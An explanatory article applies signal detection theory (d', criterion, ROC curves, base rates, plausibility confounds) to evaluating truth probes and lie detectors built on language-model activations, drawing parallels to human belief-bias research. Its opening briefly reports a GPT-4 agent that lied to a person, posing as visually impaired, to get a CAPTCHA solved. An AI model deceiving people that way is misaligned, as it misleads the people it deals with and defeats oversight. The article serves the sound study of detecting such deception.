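# Separating sensitivity from bias when scoring language model truth probes

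## Truth probes and the measures of signal detection theory

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and sorts statements into true and false. Researchers build these probes because a model's answers don't reliably show what it has learned. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) mentions a GPT-4 agent that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by posing as visually impaired. The agent's scratchpad recorded its plan to make up an excuse, which exposed the lie, but probes are meant for cases where no such text exists.

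Signal detection theory is a branch of statistics for yes-or-no decisions based on noisy evidence. It grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, and psychologists first used it to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. It is mainly used to separate two parts of performance: sensitivity, which is how well the evidence distinguishes two kinds of item, and the criterion, which is how much evidence is needed for a "yes". *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives a medical example. In 1949 Garland told the Radiological Society of North America that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The disagreement was puzzling until it emerged that some radiologists required more evidence than others before reporting a disease.

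A truth probe that labels many false statements "true" may be poor at separating true statements from false ones, or it may separate them reasonably well but have its cut-off in the wrong place. It may also respond to something other than truth, such as how believable a statement looks.

### How to build a truth probe

Scoring a truth probe requires a list of statements with known truth values. Marks and Tegmark made theirs from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", filling in the right country for some statements and a wrong one for others. They deliberately kept to simple, uncontroversial claims, because if a model hasn't learned whether a statement is true, a probe's failure on that statement isn't evidence about how the model represents truth.

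The language model then splits each statement into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, which is a vector of numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so the experimenter has to choose which layers and tokens to examine.

Most experimenters take the last token. In these models each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the end of the statement receives information from all of it. Marks and Tegmark tested this choice by running a model on a prompt asking for a verdict on "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and on the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto. They copied activations one at a time from the true version into the false one and recorded how far each changed the model's preference for the word "TRUE".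 The activations over the end of the statement and its closing full stop mattered, so they placed their probes there.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, choose the layer with the highest ratio of variance between the true and false classes to variance within each class. In Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, counting from zero. In the older Llama-2-7B, only the statements about Spanish translations produced a clear peak. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, instead train a separate probe at every layer. Their results give a good reason to do this, because probes for simple facts about cities became nearly perfect in the early to middle layers, while probes for arithmetic reached that level in much later layers.

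Two methods of turning activations into a score are common. Logistic regression fits a weight vector w so that the logistic function, applied to the weighted sum w·h of an activation h, gives a value between 0 and 1 that is as close as possible to the label. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the average training activation from every h and fit no intercept. The difference of class means requires no fitting. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true statements, and scores a new statement by projecting its activation onto the resulting direction.

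Marks and Tegmark favour the difference of means over logistic regression, which can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. If the model represents an irrelevant feature along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression will tilt its weights to cancel that feature. This helps classification, but the weights no longer point along the truth direction. When the test data resemble the training data, the difference of means can get the same benefit if it is corrected for the covariance of the activations. This correction makes it equivalent to Fisher's linear discriminant analysis. On the larger models they tested, the two methods classified about equally well.

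*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues separated unambiguous truths from falsehoods with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. But a probe has thousands of numbers to work with, so its training might create the separation by itself. Bao and colleagues tested for this with statements about classes of animals. On the trained Llama-3.1-8B, all four of their probe types scored every held-out true statement above every false one. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the same probes scored a true statement above a false one in only 50% to 58% of pairs. So the separation comes from what the model learned in training, though this doesn't show that what it learned is truth.

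A probe outputs a score, and researchers must choose the threshold above which an item counts as true. A logistic probe's scores lie between 0 and 1 but need not be probabilities, so 0.5 is not necessarily the right threshold. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies internal signals for checking a model's reasoning, notes that rebalancing the classes during training shifts the scale of the output. Researchers often set the threshold by a rule. *Did you lie?* (2026), an evaluation of lie detectors, sets it so that 1% of the replies in Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, trigger the detector. When Marks and Tegmark score a prompted model for comparison with their probes, they set the threshold so that half of all statements are classified as true, which in effect assumes that half of them are true.

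### Hits, false alarms, d' and the criterion

A threshold converts a probe's scores into labels of true or false, and two rates fully describe those labels. The hit rate H is the share of true items that the probe labels true, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of false items that it labels true.

Signal detection theory explains the two rates with a simple model. The scores of true items follow a bell curve, those of false items follow another bell curve of the same width, and the curves overlap. Take the common standard deviation as the unit and put zero midway between the two means. The true items then centre on +d'/2 and the false items on −d'/2, with the threshold at some point c. With Φ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, the model predicts

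H = Φ(d'/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d'/2 − c).

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses these same two equations for human recognition memory, with "old" and "new" items in place of true and false ones. Solving them for the unknowns gives the standard formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA))/2

Here z is the inverse of Φ and converts a proportion into standard deviations, so z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 0.99. The sensitivity d' is the distance between the two means, and it is 0 when the score doesn't separate the classes. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint, and a negative value means a bias toward answering "true". Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of its sign, so comparing papers requires checking which convention each one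 uses. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite z and need a correction.

Take two imaginary probes and a test set that is half true and half false.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | .84 | .98 |
| False-alarm rate FA | .16 | .30 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| d' | 1.99 | 2.58 |
| c | 0 | −0.76 |
| Accuracy with the threshold at the midpoint | 84% | 90% |

Probes A and B are equally accurate, but B's d' is clearly higher, which means it separates true statements from false ones better. B's accuracy is no higher than A's because its threshold accepts 30% of the false statements as true. Moving that threshold to the midpoint between the mean scores of true and false statements would raise B's accuracy to 90% without retraining. Probe A's threshold is already optimal, so its accuracy could improve only with a score that better separates the two classes.

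Real models can differ in the same way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on When2Call, a test of whether a model should call a software tool. The models separated examples that needed a call from those that didn't about equally well, with balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on each class) of 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. But they had opposite criteria. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

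### ROC curves and unequal spread

A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates depends on where the threshold is set. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve removes that dependence by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, from the highest score to the lowest. The curve for a good score bends away from the diagonal, which is what a useless score produces, towards the top left corner, where hits are frequent and false alarms are rare.

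The area under this curve, the AUROC, has a direct reading: it is the chance that a randomly chosen true item outscores a randomly chosen false one. It runs from .5 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one, and a value below .5 means that the score tends to rank items backwards. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or squeezing the scale changes nothing. If the two bell curves have equal width, the area and d' are interchangeable:

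AUROC = Φ(d'/√2), or d' = √2 · z(AUROC).

For the two imaginary probes this gives .92 and .97.

A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold someone needs. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth probe on one model, Qwen3-32B, froze it, and scored 200 held-out statements inside each of 15 models. The median AUROC was .96. But with the threshold strict enough to hold false alarms to 1%, the median hit rate was .50, so the probe missed half of the true statements. At 5% false alarms, the median hit rate was .76. Both pairs of rates convert to a d' of about 2.3, which is too low for a high hit rate at a strict threshold. The AUROC converts to a d' of about 2.5, so the figures fit the equal-width model about as well as can be expected of medians over models.

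The assumption of equal width can fail, and plotting z(H) against z(FA) instead of the raw rates shows whether it does. Under the bell-curve model, this z-ROC is a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the false items' scores divided by that of the true items' scores. A slope of 1 means equal spread, and a slope below 1 means the scores of true items vary more than those of false items.

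When the scores of true and false items have unequal variances, d' depends on the threshold. Suppose the z-ROC line has a slope of 0.6 and the mean score of the true items is above that of the false items by two of the false items' standard deviations. A lenient threshold at the mean of the false items gives H = .88, FA = .50 and d' = 1.2. A strict threshold at the mean of the true items gives H = .50, FA = .02 and d' = 2.0. Both thresholds are applied to the same scores, but a reader who saw only the two values of d' would conclude that one probe was much better than the other. The area under the ROC curve is still usable. Stanislaw and Todorov give it as Φ(intercept/√(1 + slope²)), using the intercept and slope of the z-ROC line, and in this example it is .85 at any threshold.

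Slopes well below 1 occur in language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three small models answer trivia questions and found slopes of 0.57, 0.63 and 0.78, against a typical value of about 0.80 for human recognition memory. These numbers don't carry over to truth probes, because the evidence variable was the log-probability a model gave to its own answer and the two classes were right and wrong answers, but they are a reason to check a probe's slope. The check is easy because a probe gives a continuous score for every item. Psychologists usually can't observe the strength of a memory, so they have to ask for confidence ratings to get more than one point on the curve.

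### The best threshold when true and false items are not equally common

The midpoint is the best threshold only if true and false items are equally frequent and the two kinds of error equally costly. Let p be the share of true items. On the scale with zero at the midpoint, the height of the true curve divided by the height of the false curve at a score x is exp(d'·x). Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the prior odds p/(1 − p). "True" is the better verdict wherever the product exceeds 1, which puts the best threshold at

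ln((1 − p)/p)/d'.

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the same rule with the mean of the noise distribution as the zero point, which adds d'/2.

With d' = 2, the best threshold is −0.69 when 80% of the items are true and +0.69 when 20% are. At −0.69, the hit rate is .95, the false-alarm rate is .38, and overall accuracy is 89%, compared with 84% at the midpoint. So a probe with a negative c and many false alarms may be using the best threshold. Because d' is in the denominator, the best threshold is further from the midpoint when the evidence is weaker. At d' = 1 and p = .8, it is −1.39, where the probe labels 81% of the false items true. Its accuracy is 81%, barely above the 80% achieved by labelling every item true.

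The formula can also weight one kind of error more heavily than the other. Landy adds the logarithm of the ratio of the two weights to the logarithm of the odds before dividing by d'. If 80% of the items are true but accepting a falsehood is four times as bad as rejecting a truth, the two terms cancel and the best threshold returns to the midpoint.

The usual way of fitting a probe can badly misplace the threshold without anyone noticing. Centring the activations and fitting no intercept places the score of zero at the average of the training data. With balanced classes, that average is the midpoint between the class means. With 80% true items and d' = 2, it is 0.6 standard deviations above the midpoint, while the best threshold is 0.69 below. A probe with its threshold at zero would then classify 71% of such items correctly, compared with 80% for labelling everything true, but its AUROC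 would still be .92.

### Two meanings of "bias"

In signal detection theory, bias means the position of the threshold. A biased probe labels statements true too often or too rarely, given the base rate and the consequences of each kind of error. This bias affects c but not the ROC curve, and anyone with some labelled items from the relevant population can correct it. Confusingly, machine learning also calls the intercept of a regression its "bias term", though the two usages are related because changing the intercept moves the threshold.

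People also call a probe biased when its score follows the wrong variable. Suppose a probe has learned how probable a statement is as text. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth correlates at .85 with the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gives the statement, and at .95 in the Spanish translations. A score that tracked only probability would therefore do very well on both sets. It could have a high d', a criterion of zero and a good ROC curve, and all of these would correctly describe how it separates the items in those sets.

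Moving the threshold can't correct a probe that tracks something other than truth, because the error is in how the score orders the items. Whether d' or the AUROC reveals this error depends on which items are in the test. For this reason, Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw probe score can't be interpreted without knowing how well simple features of the input would have predicted the same labels. Scores can change drastically when the test items separate truth from a rival feature. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), one truth probe had an AUROC of .982 on items where truth conflicted with likelihood, but .070 on items where truth conflicted with obedience to instructions. Under the equal-width conversion, these correspond to d' values of about +3.0 and −2.1, respectively.

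## What d', the criterion and the ROC curve can identify in principle

A small model of a probe's score shows exactly how d' and the AUROC depend on the items in the test set. Suppose the score depends on two properties of a statement: its truth, and its plausibility, which is how believable it looks from general knowledge. The model adds the two together with some noise:

score = (δ/2)·t + β·p + noise

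Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is +1 for a plausible statement and −1 for an implausible one, and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Among equally plausible statements, the average scores of true and false statements differ by δ, so δ is the d' within each level of plausibility. The weight on plausibility is β, so a plausible statement scores 2β higher on average than an implausible one with the same truth value. Real plausibility comes in degrees and might interact with truth, but this simple sum is enough to show where the measures fail.

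### A probe that responds only to plausibility

If δ = 0 and β = 1, the score contains no information about truth beyond what plausibility supplies. Suppose we test this probe on equal numbers of true and false statements, where 90% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones are plausible. Truth and plausibility then have a correlation of .80, slightly lower than that between truth and log-probability in Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities.

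Grouping the pairs of one true and one false statement by plausibility gives the AUROC. In 81% of pairs, only the true statement is plausible. The average scores of the two statements then differ by 2, and the difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the true statement scores higher with probability Φ(2/√2) = .92. In 18% of pairs, the two statements are equally plausible, and the true one scores higher half the time. In the remaining 1%, only the false statement is plausible, and the true one scores higher with probability .08. The weighted average of these probabilities is the AUROC, .84, which converts to a d' of about 1.39.

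With the threshold at zero, the hit rate is .77, the false-alarm rate is .23 and the criterion is 0. These figures look normal, but the AUROC within each stratum (each group of equally plausible statements) is .50, which is chance. The probe labels 84% of plausible statements true, and the rate is the same for those that are true and those that are false. For implausible statements, both rates are 16%.

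For a probe of this kind the pooled AUROC has a simple formula. If a is the share of true statements that are plausible and b is the share of false statements that are plausible,

AUROC = .5 + (a − b)·(Φ(β√2) − .5).

Swapping the 90% and the 10% changes the sign of a − b and lowers the AUROC to .16, even though the probe is the same. When a equals b, the AUROC is .50 however large β is. On the original test set, even a noiseless plausibility score couldn't exceed an AUROC of .90, because 10% of the statements in each class have the "wrong" plausibility. A higher AUROC would mean that the score reflects something besides this two-level plausibility, though that could be another confound.

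The table compares this probe with two others. One responds only to truth, with δ chosen to give the same AUROC on the original test set, and the other responds to both properties.

| | Truth only (δ = 1.39, β = 0) | Plausibility only (δ = 0, β = 1) | Both (δ = 2, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of true and 10% of false statements plausible | .84 | .84 | .98 |
| 50% of each plausible | .84 | .50 | .84 |
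| 10% of true and 90% of false statements plausible | .84 | .16 | .58 |
| Within each stratum | .84 | .50 | .92 |

The AUROC on the original test set alone isn't enough to distinguish the truth probe from the plausibility probe. A high d' shows that a score separates the labels, but not which property of the statements produces the separation.

Perception research has the same problem. *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, by Witt, Taylor and colleagues, discusses an effect in which two objects moving towards each other seem to bounce off each other rather than pass through if a sound plays as they meet. Playing the sound only when the objects really bounced would raise d', and playing it only when they passed through each other would lower it. Neither result would show whether the sound changed what people saw or only what they answered, since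 paying people more for the right answer on each kind of trial could produce the same rise in d'.

### A probe that responds to both

With δ = 2, β = 1 and the threshold still at zero, the probe has a hit rate of .98 and a false-alarm rate of .50 among plausible statements. Among implausible statements, the rates are .50 and .02. d' is 2 in both strata because plausibility adds the same amount to the scores of true and false statements, leaving the distance between their mean scores unchanged.

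The whole effect of plausibility appears in the criterion, c. The midpoint between the two classes is at +β for plausible statements and −β for implausible ones, so a threshold at zero gives c = −β and c = +β respectively. The strata therefore differ in c by 2β, here 2 standard deviations. A false-alarm rate of .50 on plausible falsehoods is a serious practical defect, but it isn't evidence that the score lacks information about truth.

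Pooling the strata can understate sensitivity or overstate it. When plausibility is unrelated to truth, it acts as extra noise and lowers this probe's AUROC from .92 within each stratum to .84 when pooled. When plausibility mostly agrees with truth, the pooled AUROC is .98.

Training also favours such a mixture. In the original test set, 90% of the plausible statements are true, so the rule for unequal base rates puts the best threshold for them at −ln(9)/2, or 1.10 below their midpoint, and the best threshold for implausible statements 1.10 above theirs. A probe can get the same benefit with a single threshold by adding 1.10·p to its score, which raises accuracy from 84% to 93%. If a model's activations represent both truth and plausibility, fitting a probe for accuracy on data like these will therefore favour using plausibility, even when the truth signal is strong.

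### Did the threshold move, or did the scores?

In the last example, c changed by 2 while the threshold stayed at zero, because both score distributions moved. The hit and false-alarm rates would have been the same if the distributions had stayed in place and the threshold had been −1 for plausible statements and +1 for implausible ones. Since c is measured from the midpoint between the distributions to the threshold, it changes when either the midpoint or the threshold moves.

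Landy explains that shifting or stretching the whole evidence axis does not change the response rates. Two rates can therefore determine only d' and the relative position of the criterion, not the separate locations of the two means and the threshold.

Psychologists debated this ambiguity in research on false memory. Roediger and McDermott (1995) had people listen to lists of words such as "thread", "pin" and "eye". Many later claimed to have heard the theme word, "needle", which was not on the list. In one experiment the false-alarm rate for theme words was .72, higher than the hit rate of .65 for words people had heard. Miller and Wolford (1999) then included the theme word in some lists, which let them calculate sensitivity and bias for it. Their bias measure, which is related to c, was −1.19 for theme words, −0.35 for other related words and +0.42 for unrelated words. They concluded that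 people lower their threshold for reporting the theme word because it fits the list so well, rather than falsely remembering it.

Wixted and Stretch (2000), in *The Case Against a Criterion-Shift Account of False Memory*, showed that these numbers can't support that conclusion. In their additive model of memory strength, presentation plays the role that truth plays above, and association with the list plays the role of plausibility. Hearing a word adds 1 unit of strength. Association adds 2 units to theme words, 1 to related words and none to unrelated words. With one fixed threshold at 1.5, d' is 1 for all three kinds of word, and c is −1, 0 and +1. In the rival model, association adds no strength but moves the threshold to −0.5 for theme words, 0.5 for related words and 1.5 for unrelated words. This gives the same values of d' and c, so a change in c doesn't imply a change in the decision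 rule. Witt and colleagues found the same equivalence when they simulated a visual illusion.

They make an exception for experiments in which a signal is either present or absent. In these experiments, a perceptual effect can move only the signal distribution, and they argue that any change in c must therefore come from the decision. This is not quite right if c is measured from the midpoint between the two distributions. If the average score of the true items rises by 1 while the false items' scores and the threshold stay fixed, the midpoint rises by 0.5 and c falls by 0.5.

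Wixted and Stretch describe an earlier experiment by the same two psychologists that has this pattern. People studied red words five times and blue words once. Their false-alarm rates for new words were nearly equal, .20 for red and .18 for blue, which suggests that they used one threshold for both colours. The hit rates were .82 and .58, and c was −0.03 for red and 0.36 for blue. A truth probe would show the same pattern if it scored well-known truths higher than obscure ones but scored all falsehoods alike. In such cases z(FA) is a better guide to the threshold than c, because it depends only on the false items.

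An external scale of evidence doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Dong and colleagues assign each question an evidence score and find the crossing point of a model's Yes-rate on that scale, their counterpart of c. But *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* points out that a sideways shift in such a curve can come from perception, the decision or both, and that a simple two-choice task can't separate them.

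Researchers who study people therefore look for additional measurements. In *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation*, Witthoft, Sha and colleagues (2018) had people judge faces as happy or sad after looking at a happy or a sad face for some time. They recorded response times as well as answers, because a change in the sensory evidence and a change in how much evidence a person requires predict different patterns of response times. In their model, both changes contributed to the shift in judgements. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination* interpreted a shift in c as perceptual because brain recordings showed a matching asymmetry.

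A truth probe makes this much easier because the researcher chose the threshold and has a score for every statement. If the probe's weights and threshold stay fixed and c still differs between plausible and implausible statements, the scores must have shifted. The difference between the average scores of plausible truths and implausible truths then estimates 2β directly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) draws the same contrast for judgements in general, between people, whose cues researchers have to infer from their judgements, and language models, whose internal states researchers can record.

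This advantage requires a fixed axis and labelled statements. Refitting the probe for each condition, or moving to another layer or model, produces a new axis with its own zero and unit, so positions on the two axes aren't comparable. If the average score rises in an unlabelled collection, the collection may contain more true statements, or the score distributions for true and false statements may both have moved.

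Laubrock distinguishes how a model encodes information in its internal states from how it turns those states into an answer. A probe measures the encoding, so its score is not the evidence behind the model's own answer, and its threshold doesn't show where the model divides "Yes" from "No".

The hardest ambiguity is how to interpret a positive β, and even having every score doesn't resolve it. The probe could be picking up a plausibility feature separate from the model's estimate of truth, or that estimate could itself rise with plausibility, which is sensible when the model hasn't learned the answer. Both produce the same scores in the additive model. A within-stratum AUROC of .50 would show that the score adds nothing beyond plausibility, but it wouldn't settle which explanation is correct.

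### What "tracking base rates" can mean

The complaint that a probe merely tracks base rates can refer to quite different things, and only some of them affect the AUROC.

A probe can learn the share of true statements in its training data. If 80% are true, logistic regression can raise its intercept by ln(.8/.2), or 1.39 in log-odds, compared with balanced training. Every score rises by the same amount, so at a fixed threshold the criterion c becomes more negative and the AUROC stays the same. Laubrock weighted the two classes equally when fitting probes, which prevents this shift.

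A prompt can also state what share of the statements to follow are true, such as 80%. The model processes this number as part of its input, so the number can alter the activations. Laubrock calculates that raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should raise an ideal observer's log-odds for every item by ln(16), or 2.77. Laubrock's main items were texts written by people or by AI, but the arithmetic is the same for true and false statements. An equal shift for all items works like a change of intercept, but a shift that is larger for some items than for others can reorder them and change the AUROC.

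Pooling scores across prompts can also inflate the AUROC. Suppose half of the statements follow a prompt that correctly gives the share of true statements as 80%, and the other half follow one that correctly gives it as 20%. A score that reflected only the stated share would have an AUROC of .80 over the whole collection but .50 under each prompt. The stated share would be a confound, as plausibility is, and the researcher should compute the AUROC separately for each prompt.

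Finally, "base rate" can mean how often a statement, or something like it, occurs in text, which varies from statement to statement. Language models learn to predict text, so this frequency affects the likelihood (the probability a model gives to a statement's wording), which belongs in the β term of the additive model. A test set with equal numbers of true and false statements doesn't remove this confound, because the likelihoods can still differ between the two classes.

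### When the AUROC is independent of the class mix

AUROC compares one true item with one false item at a time, so the number of items in each class has no effect on its expected value. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves (2025)* expresses the whole ROC curve through the score distributions of the two classes, with no term for how common each class is. This result holds only if those distributions stay the same when the class mix changes.

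Changing the share of true statements in a test set doesn't affect the AUROC if the mix of statements within each class stays the same, but often the mix changes too. For example, the plausibility-only probe has an AUROC of .84 on a test set of 100 true and 100 false statements, where 90 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones are plausible. Adding 300 true statements, 270 of them plausible, raises the share of true statements to 80% and leaves the AUROC at .84. If all 300 added statements are true but implausible, the share also rises to 80%, but only 90 of the 400 true statements are now plausible, and the AUROC falls to .55. The drop comes from the lower proportion of plausible statements among the true ones, though someone who saw only the totals might attribute it to the base rate.

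Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against using ROC analysis to predict performance under a new class mix if the classes contain subclasses whose frequencies can change at different rates, or if the class depends causally on the attributes. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the warning applies mainly to problems where the attributes cause the class. For example, whether someone plays golf depends on the playing conditions and on other commitments. If golf becomes more common, those causes have probably changed, and a classifier's hit and false-alarm rates will probably change with them. An infection, by contrast, causes the symptoms used to diagnose it. An epidemic produces more patients, but each patient tends to have the same symptoms as before,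 so the ROC curve should stay the same.

Fawcett and Flach concede that even in problems of the infection type, error rates may change when the mix of subclasses within a class changes. Their example is telephone fraud, where legitimate customers include businesses, teenagers and people who carry a phone only for emergencies. If one group grows faster than the others, the behaviour of legitimate customers as a class changes, and the error rates may change too.

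Template-based test sets are close to the infection case, since the experimenter picks a truth value and then writes a statement to match. Statements collected from real documents are closer to the golf case. Their topic and source affect how likely they are to be true, so a collection with more true statements will usually contain different ones. The subclass problem applies to both kinds of test set, because a set of true statements always mixes familiar and obscure ones.

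Even where the AUROC carries over, it doesn't give the accuracy at any particular class balance. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities (2025)* shows that it amounts to an average of accuracy over many class balances, with weights the user doesn't choose.

### What an AUROC below .5 means

An AUROC clearly below .5 can't come from a badly placed threshold. Moving the threshold is equivalent to adding a constant to every score, and *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves (2019)* states that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores changes the ROC curve. The hit and false-alarm rates lead to the same conclusion, because in the equal-width model with a positive d', the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate at every threshold. An extreme threshold pushes both rates towards 0 or 1, which only shrinks the gap between them.

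Laubrock uses this argument to interpret two results. After post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), Gemma 3 12B had a d' of −0.81 when it judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. In 23 of 36 conditions with the plain prompt, models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Bias alone could explain such uniform answers, but not the negative d'. A bias towards "human" raises the preference for that answer equally on all texts, so it can't make the preference for "AI" stronger on human texts than on AI texts, as it was here.

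Under the additive model, a score can order the items backwards for more than one reason. In a conflict set, every true statement is implausible and every false one is plausible. The AUROC on this set is Φ((δ − 2β)/√2), which is below .5 whenever 2β is larger than δ. A probe with δ = 2 and β = 1.5 has a strong truth signal but an even stronger plausibility signal, and its AUROC is .24. The AUROC is also .24 for a probe with δ = 0 and β = 0.5, which has no truth signal, and for a probe with δ = −1 and β = 0, which has learned truth with the wrong sign.

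Comparing true and false statements of equal plausibility distinguishes these probes, whose AUROCs are then .92, .50 and .24. If the test set has no such pairs, a researcher can add an agreement set, in which every true statement is plausible and every false one is implausible. The value of d' is δ + 2β on the agreement set and δ − 2β on the conflict set, so δ is the average of the two values and β is a quarter of their difference. This works only if the additive model holds and both AUROCs are far enough from 0 and 1 for d' to be reliable.

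The AUROC of .070 in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* has the same ambiguity. If β represents obedience to instructions instead of plausibility, this AUROC implies that δ − 2β was about −2.1. Obedience therefore outweighed truth in that probe's score, but δ could have been 0 or 2.

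## Human experiments on plausibility and response bias

When people judge whether an argument is logically valid, they accept it more readily if they already believe its conclusion. Psychologists have studied this effect, called belief bias, for decades, and it closely resembles the truth probe's problem. Validity corresponds to truth, and the believability of the conclusion corresponds to plausibility.

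Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give an example of a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion: "All flowers have petals, and all roses have petals, so all roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because they allow for things with petals that aren't flowers. Many people call the argument valid anyway.

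### The experiment by Evans and colleagues

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) used four kinds of syllogism, crossing validity with believability. If no cigarettes are inexpensive and some addictive things are inexpensive, it follows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is believable. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gives an equally valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion, that some cigarettes are not addictive. Pairing each set of premises with the other conclusion gives two invalid arguments. Each conclusion and each set of premises therefore appears in one valid and one invalid argument, so neither is enough on its own to tell whether an argument is valid.

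Trippas and colleagues report how often people accepted each kind as valid:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | .92 | .46 |
| Invalid argument | .92 | .08 |
| Difference | 0 | .38 |

When people believed the conclusion, they accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often, but when they didn't, they accepted valid arguments 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones. Researchers took the difference in acceptance rates as a measure of reasoning ability and concluded that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions. One explanation was that people accept believable conclusions without checking the argument, and examine it only when the conclusion looks wrong. Another was that an unbelievable conclusion makes people search for counterexamples. A different theory held that unbelievable content is harder to process, and so predicted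 that people would reason worse about it.

The difference between raw hit and false-alarm rates measures ability only under a particular model of how people answer. Suppose that, with probability D, people detect whether an argument is valid, and that they otherwise guess "valid" with probability g. The hit rate is then D + (1 − D)g and the false-alarm rate is (1 − D)g. The difference is D regardless of g, and the ROC is a straight line with a slope of 1.

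If people instead judge by a graded impression of the argument's strength, the ROC is curved, and the raw difference between the hit and false-alarm rates shrinks as both approach 1. With a d' of 1 and the threshold at the midpoint, the difference is .38. Moving the threshold down by one standard deviation cuts it to .24 with no change in sensitivity.

The difference remains after converting Evans and colleagues' rates to d', which is 0 for believable conclusions and 1.30 for unbelievable ones. But this conversion assumes that the strengths of valid and invalid arguments have equal spread. If the strengths of valid arguments vary more, both points can lie on a single z-ROC line with a slope of 0.54, and believability need not affect sensitivity. One pair of rates per condition isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

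### Confidence ratings and the dispute over bias

Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) got more points on each ROC curve by asking people how confident they were in each judgement. Each level of confidence can be treated as a threshold, which gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The ROCs were curved, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell along the same curve. Dube and colleagues concluded that believability changes how readily people answer "valid" but not their ability to recognise validity.

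Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, give the rates from one of these experiments. When conclusions were believable, people accepted 86% of valid arguments and 61% of invalid ones. When conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 68% and 32%. The raw differences are .25 and .36, which researchers would once have taken as evidence that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions. The values of d' are closer together, at 0.80 and 0.94, while c is −0.68 for believable conclusions and 0 for unbelievable ones. Both points lie on a z-ROC line with a slope of 0.82, so a modest difference in spread between the distributions for valid and invalid arguments would account for the remaining gap in d'.

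Rotello and Heit also found a fault in how neuroscientists had analysed such data. The neuroscientists compared people's accuracy on congruent problems, where validity and believability point to the same answer, with their accuracy on incongruent ones, where they point to opposite answers. In the experiment just described, accuracy was 77% on congruent problems and 54% on incongruent ones. But when all four combinations of validity and believability are equally common, this gap equals the rate of "valid" answers to believable problems minus the rate for unbelievable ones. It can therefore be large even if people distinguish valid from invalid arguments equally well for believable and unbelievable problems.

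Dube and colleagues had also run an experiment with abstract problems, which had no believable or unbelievable content. They told one group that 85% of the conclusions were valid and another that 15% were, although the true figure was 50% for both. Rotello and Heit treated the first group's answers as if they concerned believable conclusions and the second group's as if they concerned unbelievable ones. "Congruent" accuracy was 74% and "incongruent" accuracy was 44%. The same arithmetic applies to a truth probe with a fixed threshold. If the probe is less accurate on a conflict set than on an agreement set, that may only mean that it labels plausible statements true more often than implausible ones.

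Klauer and Kellen (2011) disputed Dube and colleagues' conclusion. They argued that the ROC is straight for plain "valid" or "invalid" answers, which most experiments collect, and that an earlier detect-or-guess model fitted the old data significantly better and the new data somewhat better. They also objected to inferring a moving threshold from overlapping curves, because believable conclusions might make both valid and invalid arguments seem stronger, which would produce the same curves even if the threshold stayed fixed.

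Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to separate these two explanations. They used arguments about familiar categories, such as beers and drinks, and put a nonsense word in the premises so that only the conclusion could be believable or unbelievable. One group of 38 students judged both kinds of conclusion, a second group of 40 saw only believable conclusions, and a third group of 39 saw only unbelievable ones.

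Stephens and colleagues reasoned that if believability adds strength, the two separate groups would each set a threshold to suit the arguments they saw, and so would accept arguments at the same rates. If believability instead makes people's thresholds more lenient, the groups should differ just as the two kinds of argument differ when one person judges both. The groups did differ, and Stephens and colleagues concluded that belief bias is a response bias.

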